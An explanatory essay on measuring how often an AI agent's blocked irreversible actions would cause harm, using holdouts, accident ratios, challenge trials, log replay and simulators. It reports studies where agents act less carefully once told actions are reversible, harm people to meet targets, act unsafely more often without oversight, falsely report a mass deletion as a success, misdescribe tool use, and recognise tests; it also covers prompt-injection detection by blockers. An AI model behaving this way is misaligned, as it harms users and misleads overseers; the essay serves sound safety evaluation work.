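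Angrist and Rokkanen had more success with other facts about the students. They proposed that a student's rank might not matter once they knew the student's earlier test scores and background. They partly tested this by checking whether rank still predicted later scores among similar students on each side of the cutoff. For ninth-grade applicants it mostly didn't, so they compared admitted students with similar students who weren't admitted, even far from the cutoff, and found effects much like those at the cutoff. They also describe a more cautious version, which assumes that rank stops mattering only within a set distance of the cutoff.

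For the shop, the largest possible loss corresponds to rank. If new customers have a harm rate of 50% at both $20 and $180, and long-standing customers 10% at both, then the amount doesn't help predict harm once the shop knows which type of customer it is dealing with. That would support using the same rates for a $250 refund, but it would be much weaker evidence about a $30,000 order, which is 150 times the cap. Angrist and Rokkanen looked no further than 20 percentile points from the cutoff, and their students couldn't choose a rank as easily as a thief can choose an amount.

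*Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) presents an estimator for data in which some actions have zero probability. The estimator assumes that the average difference in outcomes between actions stays constant, which may not be plausible in some applications, according to the paper's conclusion. It isn't plausible for the shop, because running a flagged action adds a loss of $80 for a refund, which is below the $200 cap, and $50,000 for a deletion, which is above it.

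### Tests the shop can run on its own data

The shop can test its extrapolation where it can check the answer. It uses the actions under $100 to predict the harm rate between $100 and $200, writes the prediction down, and then compares it with the results. A clear failure would be useful, because a method that can't predict harm at $150 from actions around $50 shouldn't be trusted to predict it at $30,000.

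A pass would be weaker evidence, partly because the shop has so few results. With 84 in each half after a year, the difference between the halves has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. If the shop predicted 26% and the true rate was 34%, it probably wouldn't notice the discrepancy.

The shop could also keep doubling the cap from $200, predicting the harm rate before each step and stopping if a prediction fails. This is the better test, since each step replaces an assumption with an observation. But covering a $30,000 order takes eight doublings, which raises the cap to $51,200. A single let-through action could then lose that much, about ten times the shop's quarterly loss budget.

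The results would also come in slowly. If each doubling makes ten more flagged actions a month eligible, a 5% draw lets through six of them a year, so collecting 84 results for a single step would take 14 years. The agent's model would change many times before then. A company running the same test in 1,000 shops could collect 84 results in about five days, but it would still have to wait for the outcomes and pay for the losses.

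The shop doesn't have to admit every kind of action at once. *Off-Policy Evaluation of Bandit Algorithm from Dependent Samples under Batch Update Policy* (2020) considers data collected in batches, where one batch might allow actions 1, 2 and 3 and the next 1, 2 and 4, so that together they cover all four. The shop could admit larger refunds in one quarter and larger orders in another. It would still have no data on any action that every batch excludes.

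The half-range test and a rising cap can't show whether results from reversible actions hold for irreversible ones, because both vary only the dollar amount. Every action they let through must still meet the undo requirement. For example, the result of a $50,000 order that the supplier will take back doesn't show how often the blocker is right about deletions.

Reversibility comes in degrees, so the shop could compare actions it can undo 95% of the time with ones it can undo 70% of the time. If the harm rates differed sharply, that would be a warning against carrying the 30% any further. But even if the rates were the same, the shop couldn't assume the same rate for actions it can never undo. A blocker may flag a permanent action on much weaker suspicion, and a thief has good reason to prefer a payment that nobody can reverse.

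To get direct evidence, the shop would have to let some irreversible actions run. It could start by dropping the undo requirement for cheap purchases, such as a $40 item marked "final sale", and paying for any loss itself. This would show how often the blocker is right when it flags small purchases that can't be undone, but it wouldn't cover the database deletion, which is permanent and far too expensive to try.

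## Have small harms predicted large ones?

To apply its 30% to irreversible actions, the shop has to assume that its blocker is right about them as often as it is about reversible ones, that they do comparable harm, and that the agent reacts to a refusal in the same way. It can't check all of this with its own data, but other people have recorded both small and large harms among coding agents, in workplaces and in vaccine trials.

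### Anthropic's comparison of flagged coding sessions

The closest evidence from agents in real use is Anthropic's comparison of flagged coding sessions. A model found unrequested harm that it graded 7 or above out of 10 in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Manual approval did worse at every severity level Anthropic tested.

The mode that led to more mild harms also led to more serious ones, as we would expect if small harms predict large ones.

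However, the agreement between levels may partly come from how Anthropic counted. "7 or above" is cumulative, and if the other levels are too, each serious session also counts at every lower level. Suppose the worst harm was graded 3 to 6 in 10% of sessions in each mode. The totals at 3 or above would then be 16.3% for manual approval and 12.4% for the other mode, so manual approval would look worse there too, even though mild harm was equally common.

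Looking only at flagged sessions can also create a gap between the modes. Suppose manual mode and auto mode each had 10,000 sessions, and 63 sessions in each mode contained serious harm. If the pipeline flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the share of flagged sessions with serious harm would be 6.3% in manual mode and 2.4% in auto mode, even though both modes had the same number of harmful sessions.

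Users also chose their own mode, and those who approve each step by hand may do so because they work on live systems, where both mild and serious mistakes are more likely. The grading model could make the same error at every level, for example by misjudging what the user had asked for. Finally, Anthropic makes the product, ran the comparison and published it in the announcement that made auto mode the default.

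Manual approval might still do worse at every level, plausibly because people stop reading the prompts. In Anthropic's August study, each of 1,053 human testers saw one dangerous command among the usual prompts, and only 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Someone who approves prompts without reading them will let through both small and large mistakes. But people don't treat all approvals this way. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual prompts.

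Even if the comparison is sound, it would show only that one way of checking actions beats another for both mild and severe harm, but the shop needs to know how often its blocker is right about irreversible actions. Severe harm also isn't always irreversible, since a company with a good backup can restore deleted rows.

### How agents respond to higher stakes

The shop's refund results will mislead it if the agent is more or less careful with large orders than with small ones. Since 2025, researchers have tested whether agents act differently when the stakes change by varying what an action could damage, how bad the damage would be, and whether anyone could undo it.

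Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, gave agents requests such as canceling a named customer's flight reservation. The search displayed one reservation but reported that two matched the name, so a careful agent would look at the other one or ask. The researchers then made the action reversible for 13 older agents by describing it as reversible and adding a restore tool. Agents that had previously held back acted more often. Of the 12 agents that acted, 11 told the user about the doubt in at most half of the runs in which they acted.

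A holdout that lets through only reversible actions may therefore measure an agent's behavior when it is least careful. This could matter less for newer models. In the irreversible version, Claude Opus 5.5 and two recent GPT models always opened the second reservation and never canceled either one.

More severe harm also tends to make models more careful. *ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) put models in a manager's job and made them choose between missing a target and harming people to meet it. When the share of people harmed rose from 5% to 15%, every model became more likely to choose the safe option. In a parallel set of scenarios, meeting the target damaged only cheap objects such as furniture, and the sensible choice was to meet it.

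The published scores for these two sets show how well a model's behavior toward objects predicts its behavior toward people:

| Model | Damaged objects | Harmed people |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13% | 4% |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 42% | 11% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 44% | 13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 56% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97% | 79% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98% | 93% |

The last column is 100% minus the share of safe choices, so it includes the few cases where a model gave no clear answer. The table omits a restricted version of Gemini that often failed to answer in the required form.

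Both columns put the models in the same order, so models that damaged objects more often also harmed people more often. But the rate of object damage predicted the rate of harm to people much less accurately. Three models damaged objects 97% or 98% of the time, yet their rates of harming people ranged from 56% to 93%. A shop could more safely use small harms to choose between two agents than to estimate how often either one would do serious harm.

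*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) came closer to the extrapolation the shop wants to make. The researchers had an older model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, compare 14 goals in pairs by importance and 18 harms in pairs by severity, which gave each a score. The model then chose between committing a harm and losing a goal in all 252 combinations. The two scores together explained 56% of the variation in combinations left out of the fit. They explained just as much when the researchers left out a harm entirely and predicted its results from its severity score. This is encouraging, but the data included both milder and worse harms than most of those left out, while the shop has results only for mild harms.

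The way the researchers posed the choice also made a large difference. On 94 of these combinations, the model chose harm 48% of the time when it described its next step in a sentence and 74% when it had to call a tool. In a simulated mailbox, the rate was 45% when the instructions spelled out the harmful option and 3% when the model had to find the facts itself. In 84% of the runs where it had to find the facts, the model neither caused the harm nor refused, so caution doesn't explain the low rate. An agent may likewise seem safe on a complicated irreversible task only because it doesn't get far enough to do harm, and a more capable agent might.

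Agents can break financial limits and physical safety limits at quite different rates, even when the tasks match. *SEAM*, which tests whether agents notice hazards on a screen, took 47 rules with a physical limit, such as staying below 2,500 meters, and replaced each limit with a budget or entitlement limit, such as booking no tour above £250. With a reasoning step, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash broke the replacement limit in 92.6% of runs and the safety limit in 52.6%. Using the first rate to predict the second would have overestimated it by 40 percentage points.

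Without a reasoning step, the two rates were closer, at 100% and 82.3%, probably because the model hardly used the information on the screen. Across the benchmark, it almost never mentioned the relevant fact about the person before it confirmed a harmful booking. An agent that ignores warnings will ignore them whether they concern a budget or a health risk, but one that thinks about them may treat the two differently.

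Larger sums of money have no consistent effect on how models behave. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) multiplied every payoff in a game by the same number. This changed cooperation by as much as 0.636 on a scale from 0 to 1, often in opposite directions across the five models. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), models made broadly similar choices at ordinary and high payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other. The exception was Mistral Large, which betrayed its partner more often as payoffs rose.

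Another experiment, in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025), measured how consistent a model's choices about risk were, with 1 being perfectly consistent. Qwen scored 0.932 at 10 times the original stakes and 0.802 at 1,000 times. A $30,000 order is 200 times as large as a $150 one, so the shop can't assume that its agent will handle both the same way, or guess which it will handle better.

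The kind of risk matters as well as its size. In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) edited 157 recorded agent sessions to change one kind of risk at a time, and had 20 models choose the next step. In versions where the agent had no safe way to do what the user asked, the models acted unsafely on average 60% of the time after changes to human oversight, 57% after changes to the number of people affected, and 38% after changes to how harmful the action itself was.

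Removing oversight had a particularly strong effect. Of 86 cases in which a model had acted safely in the original session, 45 became unsafe when nobody would review the action before it took effect. Some of those would have become unsafe on a rerun anyway, but only 14 of 78 safe cases became unsafe when the number of people affected changed.

Some agents take no extra care when an action is irreversible. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a model that carried out a mass deletion without asking for confirmation and reported it as a success. In another case, three models tried to make a bank transfer as soon as they had read the account balance. These are selected failures, so they don't show how often this happens.

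The stakes in experiments like these are hypothetical, and the models may have recognized that. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), models gamble for tokens linked to rewards such as money or computer chips, and the researchers don't try to convince them that they will receive those rewards. A deployed agent may behave differently when it handles a real customer's account.

### Heinrich's ratio of minor to major injuries

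Safety experts have argued for almost a century about how small harms relate to large ones. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, using insurance company records, proposed that for each major injury at work there are 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that injure nobody. *Sand casting safety assessment for foundry enterprises* reports that his data covered 550,000 accidents, of which 1,666 caused major or fatal injuries and 48,334 caused minor ones, which leaves 500,000 without injury.

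People usually draw the ratio as a triangle with the major injury at the top. According to *A chemical accident cause text mining method based on improved accident triangle*, the triangle is based on the idea that serious and minor accidents have similar risk factors. If that is true, a company can prevent deaths by studying its minor accidents, which are far more common.

But the ratio alone doesn't show that the causes are similar. Suppose ten warehouses each have 29 minor injuries a year and no major ones, while an explosives plant has 10 major injuries and no minor ones. Together they have 290 minor injuries and 10 major ones, a ratio of 29 to 1, but the warehouses could halve their minor injuries without preventing any major ones.

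The ratio also varies between accounts. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations* describes a later version with 10 minor injuries for each major one. A company with 290 minor injuries would expect 10 major injuries under Heinrich's ratio and 29 under the later one.

Some researchers treat the ratio as a fact and work backward from it. The foundry study starts with the single explosion that Chinese authorities had recorded in sand casting since 2001, and infers that 29 minor-injury accidents and 300 without injury also occurred. Nobody observed those accidents, so they aren't evidence for the ratio.

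Some researchers still defend Heinrich's theory. *Detection of Common Causes between Air Traffic Serious and Major Incidents* cites a statistical study by Marshall and colleagues that supports it for accidents at work, as well as applications of the theory to railways, construction and the chemical industry. However, evidence that workplaces with more minor accidents also have more major ones may reflect workplace size, because large workplaces have more accidents of every kind.

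A better defense is that the exact ratio doesn't matter. British railways and Australian mines study near misses to find operator errors and system faults. That can save lives whenever a near miss reveals a fault that could also kill someone, whether the true ratio is 29 to 1 or 10 to 1.

### Fatal accidents with different causes

Records of Mexican workers show how much fatal and minor accidents can differ. The table gives figures from *Factors Associated with Fatal Occupational Accidents among Mexican Workers* for three groups of injuries.

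| | No disability | Temporary disability | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involved transportation | 4.6% | 8.7% | 40.3% |
| Happened at a low-risk company | 30.8% | 40.8% | 15.1% |
| Someone failed to secure equipment or prevent a hazard | 41.1% | 37.9% | 28.4% |

Transportation was involved in two of every five deaths but in fewer than one in twenty of the mildest injuries, so someone who studied only those injuries might have given it little attention.

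A single ratio hides this difference. Suppose there were 29 of the mildest injuries for each death overall, as in Heinrich's ratio. There would then be about 3 for each death in transportation accidents and about 46 in all other accidents. A company that estimated deaths by dividing its minor injuries by 29 would badly underestimate the danger from its trucks.

The last row gives Heinrich's defenders some support, because failing to secure equipment or prevent a hazard was the most common unsafe act in all three groups. But that category covers everything from starting a vehicle without precautions to failing to put up a warning sign, so two accidents in it can have little else in common. A deployer that labels every loss "agent error" would likewise make its small and large losses look alike.

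Data on workplace deaths also suggest why a familiar mistake can have a much worse result. *The Italian National Surveillance System for Occupational Injuries* covers 4,874 deaths from 2002 to 2016, excluding road traffic. Falls from height, heavy loads dropping on workers, and vehicles leaving their route and overturning caused 66% of them. A worker who slips on a roof may have made the same mistake as one who slips on a warehouse floor, but is far more likely to die. Counting slips on the floor could help a company estimate how often people slip on roofs, but not how far they would fall.

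### Infecting volunteers to test vaccines

Vaccine researchers have a problem much like the shop's. They need to find out whether a vaccine works against a dangerous disease without letting people come to serious harm. In a human challenge trial, they give healthy volunteers a vaccine or a placebo, deliberately infect them, and monitor them closely. They mostly use infections that doctors can treat or that usually clear up on their own, such as typhoid and influenza, according to *Veterinary and human vaccine evaluation methods*.

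*A Systematic Review of Human Challenge Trials, Designs, and Safety* counts 284 trials since the 1980s, in which researchers exposed 14,628 people to a pathogen. Between 68% and 70% of them became infected. These trials have an important advantage over a capped holdout. The volunteers receive the pathogen itself or a close substitute, so the small, treatable harm has the same cause as the large one.

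Even so, results from challenge trials don't always match those from ordinary life. *Using a Human Challenge Model of Infection to Measure Vaccine Efficacy* reports a trial of a new typhoid vaccine, M01ZH09, and an older one, Ty21a. Of the volunteers who received a placebo, 67% developed typhoid. Neither vaccine gave significant overall protection, although Ty21a had protected people in earlier field trials. Both vaccines did reduce the amount of bacteria in the volunteers and change the course of the illness.

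One possible reason for the mismatch is the dose. A small trial shows nothing unless many of its volunteers fall ill, but a dose large enough to cause that can overwhelm protection that would have been sufficient against ordinary exposure, as happened in some earlier trials. A small trial can also miss a real effect by chance. *Challenges for Clinical Development of Vaccines for Prevention of Hospital-Acquired Bacterial Infections* adds that a challenge trial has limited value if its strain doesn't represent the strains people encounter.

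Regulators have sometimes relied on challenge trials anyway. In 2016 the FDA approved a cholera vaccine, VaxChora, using challenge trials 10 and 90 days after vaccination and two studies of safety and immune response. *Novel Influenza Vaccines* calls it the first vaccine the agency approved on the basis of challenge trials. The approval shows that the FDA trusted the method for cholera, but not how closely the results would have matched those of a field trial.

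Malaria researchers use challenge trials as a filter. *Malaria vaccine research and development* recommends that vaccines aimed at the early stage of infection reach a set level of protection in a challenge trial before anyone starts a field trial. This makes sense because a vaccine that fails in a challenge trial will probably fail in the field too. A deployer can't use a holdout on refunds to filter blockers in the same way, because a blocker that is usually wrong about refunds could still be valuable for stopping deletions.

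Tuberculosis research shows another limit. *Exploring the ethics of tuberculosis human challenge models* explains that researchers could ethically let volunteers become infected, but not let them develop the disease. Such a trial could show that a vaccine prevents infection, but not that it helps people who already carry the bacteria. Similarly, a capped holdout could never let a changed bank account lead to an $18,000 payment, so it can't measure how often such changes lead to losses that large.

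### Looking for a shared cause

Small harms predict large ones best when both have the same cause. A near miss caused by a faulty brake is a good warning of a fatal crash, while a cut finger isn't. Before the shop applies a result to irreversible actions, it should find out what caused each loss and whether the same cause could affect those actions.

Mistaking one customer for another is a good candidate. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues tested this with 13 older agents on 87 simulated customer-service tasks for a retailer. They added a second customer with the same name and zip code as the person making the request, and the agents' search tool returned only the first match. The agents changed the wrong customer's account or used their payment method in 23% of conversations when that customer came first, and never when the right customer did. Two of the newest models made the same mistake in about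 one conversation in five.

An agent makes this mistake before the amount matters, so the same search tool could lead it to send a $40 refund to the wrong person or cancel the wrong person's $3,000 order. The researchers also tried a tool that required the customer's street address and returned an account only if the address matched. When customers knew and gave their address, this prevented the error, and the agents completed about as many tasks as they did when only one customer had the name.

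Suppose the shop finds that 50 of the year's 168 let-through actions, about 30%, did harm. In 30 cases a customer kept the shoes, in 12 the agent chose the wrong customer, and in 8 it misread the returns policy. Dishonest customers and the returns policy have nothing to do with deleting a database, so the shop shouldn't apply the full 30% to deletions.

The wrong-customer rate is 12 of 168, or about 7%. If 100 of the 420 excluded actions each month use the same search tool, the shop could estimate that about 7 of them would affect the wrong customer. It could not use its refund results to estimate the rate for the other 320.

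Even the 7% figure holds only if the blocker flags small and large actions for similar reasons and the agent takes the same care over both. The experiment with the restore tool suggests that some agents don't take the same care.

The shop also can't work out the cost of those 7 mistakes from its refunds, because deleting the wrong customer's only records could cost far more than sending that customer $40.

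## Evidence about irreversible actions that does not require carrying them out

The shop could learn what deleting a customer's records does by running the deletion on a copy of its database, where nobody loses anything. The option of using a copy is also the most serious objection to a capped holdout. An action enters the draw only if the shop can undo it, and a shop that has saved enough to undo an action can often build a copy and run the action there instead, without risking a customer's money. A copy also works for actions that nobody could undo, which the holdout never lets through.

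### What a copy leaves out

The objection holds for actions whose effects stay inside the shop's own systems. If the agent wants to delete a branch from the code server, running the command on a copy immediately shows what work would be lost. The shop should test such actions on a copy and keep them out of the draw.

Many of the shop's flagged actions affect others, though, and a copy of the shop's systems contains no customers, suppliers, later events or real money.

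| Flagged action | What a copy shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a branch on the code server | Whether the work exists anywhere else | Almost nothing |
| Refund $40 before the shoes come back | Whether the money goes to the right customer | Whether the customer returns the shoes |
| Order $150 of shoe boxes | Whether the order matches the stock list | Whether the supplier takes the boxes back, and for what fee |
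| Delete the customer database | Which records disappear, and whether the backup restores them | How many customers leave |

A deployer can have a language model play the customer, but models do this badly. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on 165 airline and retail tasks, all with the same agent. The simulated users were too cooperative. They gave all their details at the start and seldom objected when the agent made a mistake, so the agent succeeded more often with them than with people. On a 0-to-100 scale of resemblance to human users, the best simulated user scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7.

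The result also depends on which model plays the user. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that changing this model shifted an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. Neither experiment tested whether customers return their shoes, but a model that is too cooperative would probably imitate a dishonest customer poorly.

Even the software in a copy can differ from the real system's. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took users' conversations with an older ChatGPT model and had a newer model write the next reply. They used the rate of misbehavior in those replies to forecast the rate after release. Across 60 forecasts, predicted and actual rates agreed well, with a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

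The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was in how often it would use the browser as a calculator while presenting this as a web search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced their largest errors mainly to differences between the test environment and the live one. Without those differences, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

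They also simulated coding agents, using about 120,000 internal Codex sessions. Another model generated the result of each tool call, because letting an unreleased model act on live systems might have caused the harm they wanted to predict. The simulator could have access to the original session, a copy of the code, past tool results and read-only network services. A third model then tried to tell the simulated ending of a session from the real one. It mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them, which is about the rate expected from guessing.

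The simulated results looked real, but that does not show they were correct. For example, a simulated order confirmation can look genuine even when the real supplier would have refused the order.

### Rerunning only what the log leaves open

AGENT-RISK, a method that Zhao and colleagues published in October 2026, estimates what would happen if a deployer changed its blocker, which they call a gate. The method uses existing logs where they are sufficient and reruns only the rest, so the deployer doesn't have to simulate everything.

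Suppose an agent took four actions with no gate in place, and a monitoring model gave them risk scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30. The deployer is considering a gate that blocks anything above 0.94. The method has four steps:

1. Apply the new gate to the recorded scores, without running anything, and find the first action it would treat differently. Here that is the third.
2. If there is no such action, keep the session's recorded result. The new gate would have changed nothing.
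3. If the new gate would end the session at that action, count the harm done before it and drop any harm that came later.
4. If the new gate would refuse the action and let the agent try again, restore a saved copy of the session from just before that point, refuse the action, and let the agent carry on.

Only the last step needs new runs, since the log contains no refusals.

Zhao and colleagues applied this to the two retry gates described earlier, using their log of 7,200 sessions. They had decided in advance to approve a gate only if the data showed, with 95% confidence, that at most 25% of sessions would be harmful and at least 37% would complete their task. The worst-case bounds from the log had not been enough to decide whether to approve either gate. With the reruns, they could decide on both, and live tests led to the same decisions.

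| | Milder gate | Stricter gate |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions the gate would not change | 6,168 | 4,271 |
| Sessions it would change | 1,032 | 2,929 |
| Harmful sessions, predicted from log and reruns | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Harmful sessions, live | 28.8% | 16.5% |
| Decision | Rejected | Approved |

For the stricter gate, 387 of the unchanged sessions were harmful. In another 23 sessions, the harm had already happened when the gate blocked the final action. The reruns added 730 harmful sessions, for a total of 1,140 out of 7,200, or 15.8%.

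The reruns took 31,706 calls to the agent. The researchers calculated afterwards that a live test large enough to reach both decisions nine times out of ten would have taken about twice as many. But recording the log had already taken 102,779 calls. If the deployer has to create the log first, recording and reruns together take about twice as many calls as the live test, so the procedure saves calls only when the log already exists or is used to test many gates.

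The prediction also depends on restoring each session accurately. An earlier attempt by Zhao and colleagues to restore sessions partway through failed in all 10 trials. With a better method, all 3,961 restored sessions in the main experiment passed the checks, but the file check couldn't detect changes outside the saved files. In all four experiments of this kind, live harm was 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points higher than predicted.

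They also prove that enough restoration error makes reruns useless, however many the deployer runs. The limit on this error is the gap between the true harm rate and the target, divided by the share of sessions left open. For the stricter gate, that is about 9 points divided by 0.39, so the restored sessions could be off by as much as 23 points. If the true rate were 24%, 1 point below the target, an error of about 2.5 points would be too much.

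This method suits the shop's deletions far better than its refunds. The shop can restore a copy of its database from just before a flagged deletion, run the deletion there, and see what the agent does next. Refunds are harder to replay because the shop can't return a customer to the moment of deciding whether to send back a pair of shoes.

### Agents that know about the blocker

Replay and reruns both assume that the agent doesn't know the blocker has changed. Zhao and colleagues tested this assumption on 400 tasks with a gate that ends the session when it blocks an action. The gate ended 153 sessions when the agent's instructions didn't mention it and 181 when they did. The prediction from the log was about 7 percentage points too low when the instructions mentioned the gate.

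Ten of the 400 sessions were harmful with or without the announcement, so telling the agent about the blocker led to more stops but no less harm. The test can't show whether the agent reacted to the blocker or to the extra words in its instructions. Either way, a deployer that tells its agent about the blocker should include the same message in the sessions it records and reruns.

### What to record, and under which rule

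Zhao and colleagues advise deployers to record logs under the most permissive rule that is safe. A deployer can later use a log to work out what a stricter rule would have changed, but not what a looser one would have changed.

The holdout gives the shop a small permissive log of capped actions. For irreversible actions, the shop has to record one in a copy.

The log should also record when each harm occurred. If a gate would have ended a session at the third action, it would have prevented harm at the fourth but not at the second. With this timing, 300 recorded sessions were enough to show that at most 6.4% of sessions would be harmful under one gate. Without it, the lowest upper limit they could support was 15.9%.

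### A dangerous command that never ran

For its August study, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers to do coding work in a purpose-built environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Anthropic changed only the text of one permission prompt, so that it showed a dangerous command. That command never ran, so approving it did no damage.

Besides the two catch rates, 13.6% for the testers and 89% for auto mode, the published counts show how often the two agreed:

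| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If the testers had reviewed only the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, they would have caught 6 (about 5%), so adding this kind of manual review to the classifier would have helped very little.

The 13.6% figure may not apply to developers at work. The testers may have been less careful because they had no project of their own to lose, or more careful because they knew they were in a study. Every substituted command was dangerous, so the comparison doesn't measure false blocks, and a blocker that stopped everything would have scored 100%.

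The study measures detection, but the harm a blocker prevents also depends on how often the shop's agent proposes a dangerous deletion, how much the deletion would cost, and what the agent does after a block. The study can't measure those for the shop. Suppose the agent proposes two dangerous deletions a year, each would cost $50,000, and the agent does no harm after a block. A blocker that catches 89% of them prevents about $89,000 in losses a year. If the agent proposes 20 a year, the same blocker prevents about $890,000.

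The method is still very useful for irreversible actions, since the risk is the same whether the fake command would delete one file or a whole database. The shop could regularly show its blocker made-up deletions, without acting on the verdicts, to check whether it still recognizes them after each update.

### Synthetic tests and expert review

Tests on synthetic cases, such as OpenAI's, also measure detection. Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review denied 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections that tried to run remote code, steal secrets or upload data. When they added destructive deletions and data tampering, the figure fell to 90.2%. They say Auto-review mostly allowed the missed cases because it judged them not serious enough, and researchers often agreed. Some of the misses are therefore disagreements about how the cases were labeled, and running the actions in a copy could settle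 some of these.

A deployer can also tune its blocker to a test without improving it on anything else. Apollo Research guarded against this by keeping one set of attacks secret from Anthropic. After Anthropic strengthened its classifier, the classifier caught about half of the secret attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had caught. This is good evidence that the improvement extends to new attacks, but not that those attacks occur in real work.

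An agent may also behave differently if it recognizes a test. When Williams and colleagues had a model classify sessions as tests or real use, it labeled at least 98.9% of sessions from standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. This matters most for tests of the agent. A test of the blocker that replaces one command in an otherwise real session should be harder to recognize.

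Expert review covers more actions, since a specialist could read all 420 of the shop's excluded actions each month and judge which would have done harm. But the specialist can only give an opinion, because the actions never ran, and the record of the agent's actions often lacks the information needed to form a good one.

Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, used language models as judges to measure how much such records leave out. In two test environments, a judge that read only the record of the session found 53% of the confirmed harms. Adding a second judge that inspected the environment afterwards raised this to 94%. In a third environment, the gain was smaller, from 67% to 77%. There, the second judge raised false alarms on 14 of 86 harmless sessions, compared with 6 for the first.

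One example of the problem is an agent that sends a slide deck to a work group, as the user asked. The record looks routine, but the group includes an outside address, which a judge can find only by looking up the members. Someone reviewing a blocked email could also look up the group. But after a blocked deletion, the real database is unchanged, so there is no damage to inspect. The shop should run the deletion on a copy of the database and let the reviewer examine the result.

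### Checking a simulator against the holdout

The shop could build a simulator from a copy of its systems and a model that plays customers and suppliers. The holdout can help measure the simulator's accuracy, because each action let through has both a real and a simulated result.

Robotics researchers have a similar problem, since real trials are slow and simulators are inexact. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, ran many simulated trials and a few real ones, and simulated each real trial as well. They used these pairs to correct the simulator:

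corrected rate = average simulated result + average of (real result − simulated result) among the pairs

This gave about the same precision with 20% to 25% fewer real trials. The correction is valid only if the real trials are a random sample of the cases in question. The shop meets this condition for eligible actions because it draws them at random.

Suppose the shop simulates all 3,360 eligible actions in a year and saves each prediction before it knows the real result. The simulator reports harm in 20% of them. For the 168 that the shop let through, the results compare as follows:

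| | Real harm | No real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated harm | 28 | 5 |
| No simulated harm | 22 | 113 |

The simulator classed 33 of the 168 actions as harmful, but 50 did harm. Its rate was too low by 17 ÷ 168, or about 10 percentage points. The corrected rate for all eligible actions is 20% + 10% = 30%. The margin is about 6 points, compared with 7 from the holdout alone, which is a small gain for a lot of work.

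The simulator is more valuable for the 420 excluded actions a month, because the shop can run every one of them in the copy. Suppose it reports harm in 4% of them, and each harmful one would really cost $50,000. The shop still has to decide how to correct the 4%:

| Assumed error on excluded actions | Harm rate | Harm prevented in a month |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 4% | $840,000 |
| Same ratio as on eligible actions (50 real for every 33 simulated) | 6% | $1.3 million |
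| Same difference as on eligible actions (10 points) | 14% | $3.0 million |

This range is much narrower than the worst-case bounds of $0 to $21 million, but each row depends on an assumption that the holdout can't test. The $50,000 is still a guess, because the copy contains no real customers who might leave.

Using a small experiment to correct a larger, biased dataset is an established idea. *Removing Hidden Confounding by Experimental Grounding* (Kallus, Puli and Shalit, 2018) does this even where the two datasets don't fully overlap, and proves conditions under which the corrected estimate is reliable. *The Hardness of Validating Observational Studies with Experimental Data* (Fawkes, O'Riordan and colleagues, 2025) proves that an experiment can reveal bias in the larger dataset but can't remove it without a further assumption about how smoothly the correction changes from case to case.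 For the same reason, the shop's holdout can't show that a simulator is right about deletions, though it can reveal errors about refunds.

The shop can make its assumption more believable by asking why the simulator was wrong. Of the 50 harmful actions in the earlier breakdown, 30 came from customers who kept the shoes and 20 from the agent's own mistakes. Suppose the simulator caught 10 of the 30 and 18 of the 20. Then it models dishonest customers poorly but the shop's own records and rules fairly well. The harm from a deletion starts in those records, so the shop has some reason to leave out the errors about dishonest customers and stay near the 4%. But with only 20 cases, the share of the agent's harmful mistakes that the simulator catches could be anywhere from 68% to 99%.

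The shop can also test the simulator on irreversible actions that its blocker allows, such as routine emails to customers. If 0.8% of the shop's actions are irreversible, as Anthropic estimated for agents built on its models, that is about 8,000 a month. The shop could run the simulator on a random sample of the allowed ones and compare its predictions with what happened.

| | Small and reversible | Irreversible |
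|---|---|---|
| Blocker allows it | Real result known | Real result known |
| Blocker flags it | Real result known for the let-through actions | Real result never known |

With both checks, the shop no longer has to assume that the simulator works for flagged actions in general or for irreversible actions in general. It still has to assume that a simulator that does well on each group also does well on actions that belong to both, which could easily be false. For example, thousands of correctly simulated emails wouldn't show whether the copy of the database behaves like the real one when an agent deletes half the tables while customers are placing orders.
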